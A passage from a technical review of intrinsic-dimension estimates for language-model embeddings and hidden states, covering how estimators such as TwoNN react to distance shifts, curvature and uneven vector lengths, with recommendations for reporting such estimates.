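| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The change between the two radii is the most useful result here. The median estimated dimension of GPT-2's token embeddings is 389 at one radius around each token and 14 at the other, so a single figure would mean little without its radius.

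The evidence against a manifold is narrower than the title suggests, since only about one token in a thousand fails the test. If the threshold of $p = 0.001$ applied to each token separately, chance would produce about 50 failures each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models. The smallest p-values are much stronger evidence, because they are at most $3\times10^{-7}$ in every model after correction for the number of tests. A failure can also mean that the set is smooth but bends sharply, because the test is valid only within a radius that the researchers estimated by inspecting plots. Three of the four models also had at least one token that failed the looser test.

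These are embeddings, before any attention is applied. Robinson and colleagues prove that adding context can't permanently remove the irregularities, and that under certain conditions they persist in a model's output. They did not test hidden states.

A variable can trace a smooth curve in its own subspace even if the layer's hidden states as a whole form no manifold. If some features are present only in some texts, hidden states in different regions will have different dimensions, and a layer-wide estimate will blend them. TwoNN averages the logarithms of distance ratios, so if half of a layer's points have local dimension 10 and half have 30, the estimate is 15.

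### What makes the estimate rise

Schulte and Rügamer next examined the distances used to compute their estimates. In all three language models, hidden states for different prompts move apart from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distance to the first neighbour grows by about the same amount as the distance to the 64th. Adding the same amount to a short and a long distance brings their ratio closer to 1, and the estimators return high dimensions for ratios near 1. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimates fall a little.

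The effect can be large. Suppose that each point's two nearest neighbours lie at distances 1 and 1.2. TwoNN gives $1/\ln 1.2$, or about 5.5. Now let a layer write something new in directions perpendicular to everything already there, adding 3 to the squared distance between every pair of points. The two distances become

$$\sqrt{1+3}=2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{1.44+3}\approx 2.11,$$

and the estimate is about 19. If the layer had doubled every hidden state instead, the distances would be 2 and 2.4, and the estimate would still be 5.5.

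Distances alone don't distinguish between two things that could add nearly the same squared distance to every pair of prompts. The first is a large number of small independent coordinates, whose squared differences add up to a similar total for each pair. In that case, the estimate rises because the activations vary along more dimensions. The second is a vector specific to each prompt, pointing in its own direction, which adds no continuous coordinate.

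The doubling example also weakens one of the paper's explanations. Schulte and Rügamer rule out the width of the hidden state, which is 4,096 in every layer, and average cosine similarity, which stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. They propose instead that the driver is the growing length of the hidden states, which follows much the same pattern as the neighbour distances. But if the angles stay the same, lengthening all the vectors by the same factor multiplies every distance by that factor and doesn't change the estimate. Something else must change the ratios, possibly the angles between close neighbours. A point's 64 nearest neighbours make up less than 1% of its pairs, so they could move apart without noticeably changing the average cosine similarity.

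They then turn to entropy, which fits the estimates better. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along principal component $i$, the entropy of the spectrum is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

When $m$ directions share the variance equally, $S=\ln m$, so $e^S$ can be read as a count of directions, like the participation ratio. Across the layers of all three models, entropy rises and falls much as the Gride estimates do. Schulte and Rügamer found the same similarity in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They propose reading the estimates as a sign of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, rather than as the dimension of a manifold.

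This reading of the layer profiles is reasonable, but it rests on pairs of curves looking alike, and many quantities rise and then fall across a network. Experiments that change the text are more informative because they can make the two measures diverge. In Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues' experiment, shuffling made the TwoNN estimate collapse while the number of principal components rose. More varied last words may explain part of the collapse, and a component count is not the same as entropy. Still, if the estimate simply followed the spread of variance, it should have risen too.

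Uneven vector lengths also affect the estimated dimension. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) accept the Lipschitz argument and examine what else affects the estimates. They drew points from a 70-dimensional normal distribution and multiplied each point by its own random factor, which leaves the dimension at 70. DANCo, an estimator that compares both distances and angles with simulated data, gave 22.8. After they divided the factors out, it gave 71.9.

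They also compared two versions of their estimator on four convolutional networks. The first ignores differences in the average angle between neighbours, and the second accounts for them. The first version's estimates rose and fell across the layers, as did those from TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator. Where the first version's estimates peaked, the second version's were 100 to 214 dimensions lower. The height of a peak can therefore depend heavily on details of the method.

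These results leave much of Cheng and colleagues' work intact. Their controls with shuffled text and untrained models still show that the peak depends on training and on coherent text. They got very similar results in Pythia and OPT with sequences of 128 words instead of 20. Calling the peak a high-dimensional phase assumes that its height is a true dimension, but their findings about which layers change the neighbours and which ones suit probes don't depend on that.

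### Twenty circles in one layer

The example in this section shows how a set of feature curves would affect an estimate of a layer's dimension. It is an idealised calculation, not a published result or a measurement on a model.

Suppose that a layer contains 20 independent circles of radius 1, each in its own plane. One angle per circle fixes the hidden state, so the set has 20 dimensions, and it spans 40 directions. To see the local shape, you need neighbours that are close on every circle at once. A random point is within a tenth of a turn of a given point on one circle with probability 1/5. On all 20 circles the probability is

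$$\left(\tfrac15\right)^{20}\approx 10^{-14},$$

so finding one such neighbour takes about $10^{14}$ samples. Studies of language models typically use about $10^4$.

With 10,000 samples, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 4.1 away, compared with 6.3 for a random pair, and differs from it by roughly 55° on each circle. At that separation, straight-line distance grows more slowly than distance around the circle. A slightly larger radius therefore includes more points than it would in flat space, which makes the estimate too high. TwoNN should give about 25, based on how fast the number of points grows with the radius.

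Replacing each circle with the rippled curve $\gamma$, which adds waves of two and three times the frequency, leaves the set 20-dimensional but makes it span 120 directions. The same calculation for 10,000 samples now gives an estimated dimension of about 44. More than half of that estimate comes from the bending, not from additional variables.

This supports part of Schulte and Rügamer's reading, since bending the curves raises both the estimate and the entropy while the true dimension stays fixed. Increased bending may be another reason the estimate rises in early layers. Judging by Gurnee and colleagues' similarity plots, Haiku's character-count curve becomes more bent from layer 0 to layer 3. If many features' curves did the same, a layer's estimate could rise without the layer representing any new variable. Nobody has measured how common this is, and one curve among many would have little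 effect.

A layer's estimated dimension doesn't show whether a particular curve is there, let alone how it bends. An estimate of 44 might come from 20 rippled curves, from more than 40 circles or straight lines that the estimator undercounts, or from clusters and noise. Adding a representation of character count to a layer would change the total by about one dimension, which is less than the difference between two reasonable estimators.

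A layer's estimated dimension also does not show how the model uses the curve. The estimate is the same whether or not a later layer reads the subspace that contains the curve. A boundary head's twist lines up character counts with slightly larger line widths, which can determine whether the head attends to a line break. The twisted curve still has one dimension, and a pure rotation leaves every distance on it unchanged. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give the same number for a head that matches each count with an equal width and one that matches it with a width five characters larger.

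### Measuring dimension for one variable

To study a particular feature, it makes more sense to start from the variable than from the layer. Projecting single tokens into the subspace of the variable's centroid curve removes most of the other variables, so neighbouring tokens are more likely to differ in the variable being studied.

Even inside the count subspace, the estimated dimension depends on how far apart the neighbours are. Haiku's count probes are off by about 5 characters. If the scatter behind that error fills all six dimensions of the subspace, close neighbours will differ mostly by noise and the estimate will be near 6. With neighbours farther apart than the scatter, the estimate falls towards 1, then rises again when they are far enough apart for the curve to bend between them. If the scatter is about as large as the bends, the estimate may not be close to 1 at any scale. That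 would be worth reporting, because the curve would then describe the averages much better than it describes single tokens.

A published estimate should come with enough information to interpret it:

- the number of points, which neighbours the estimator compared, and the typical distances to them
- the linear dimension at a stated share of variance, and the entropy of the spectrum
- the hidden states used, whether they are last-token states, averages over tokens or whole sequences
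- the mix of last words, and the share of each point's neighbours that end in the same word

Osman and colleagues found that this share stays near 1 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B and falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers when the nouns are varied. A change in estimated dimension across layers can therefore mean that the estimator has begun to compare different words.

Shuffled text with the same last words and an untrained copy of the model are useful controls here too. Artificial data can be used to measure the estimator's error, but *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) reports that accuracy on simple manifolds doesn't carry over to other kinds of data. Artificial sets are a better test if they match the hidden states in number of points, spread of vector lengths and linear dimension. Some of the sets should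 be made of bent curves, because a ball or a flat sheet would not reveal the error in the example of the 20 circles.

None of these measurements shows that the model uses the variable, so an intervention on its value is still necessary.
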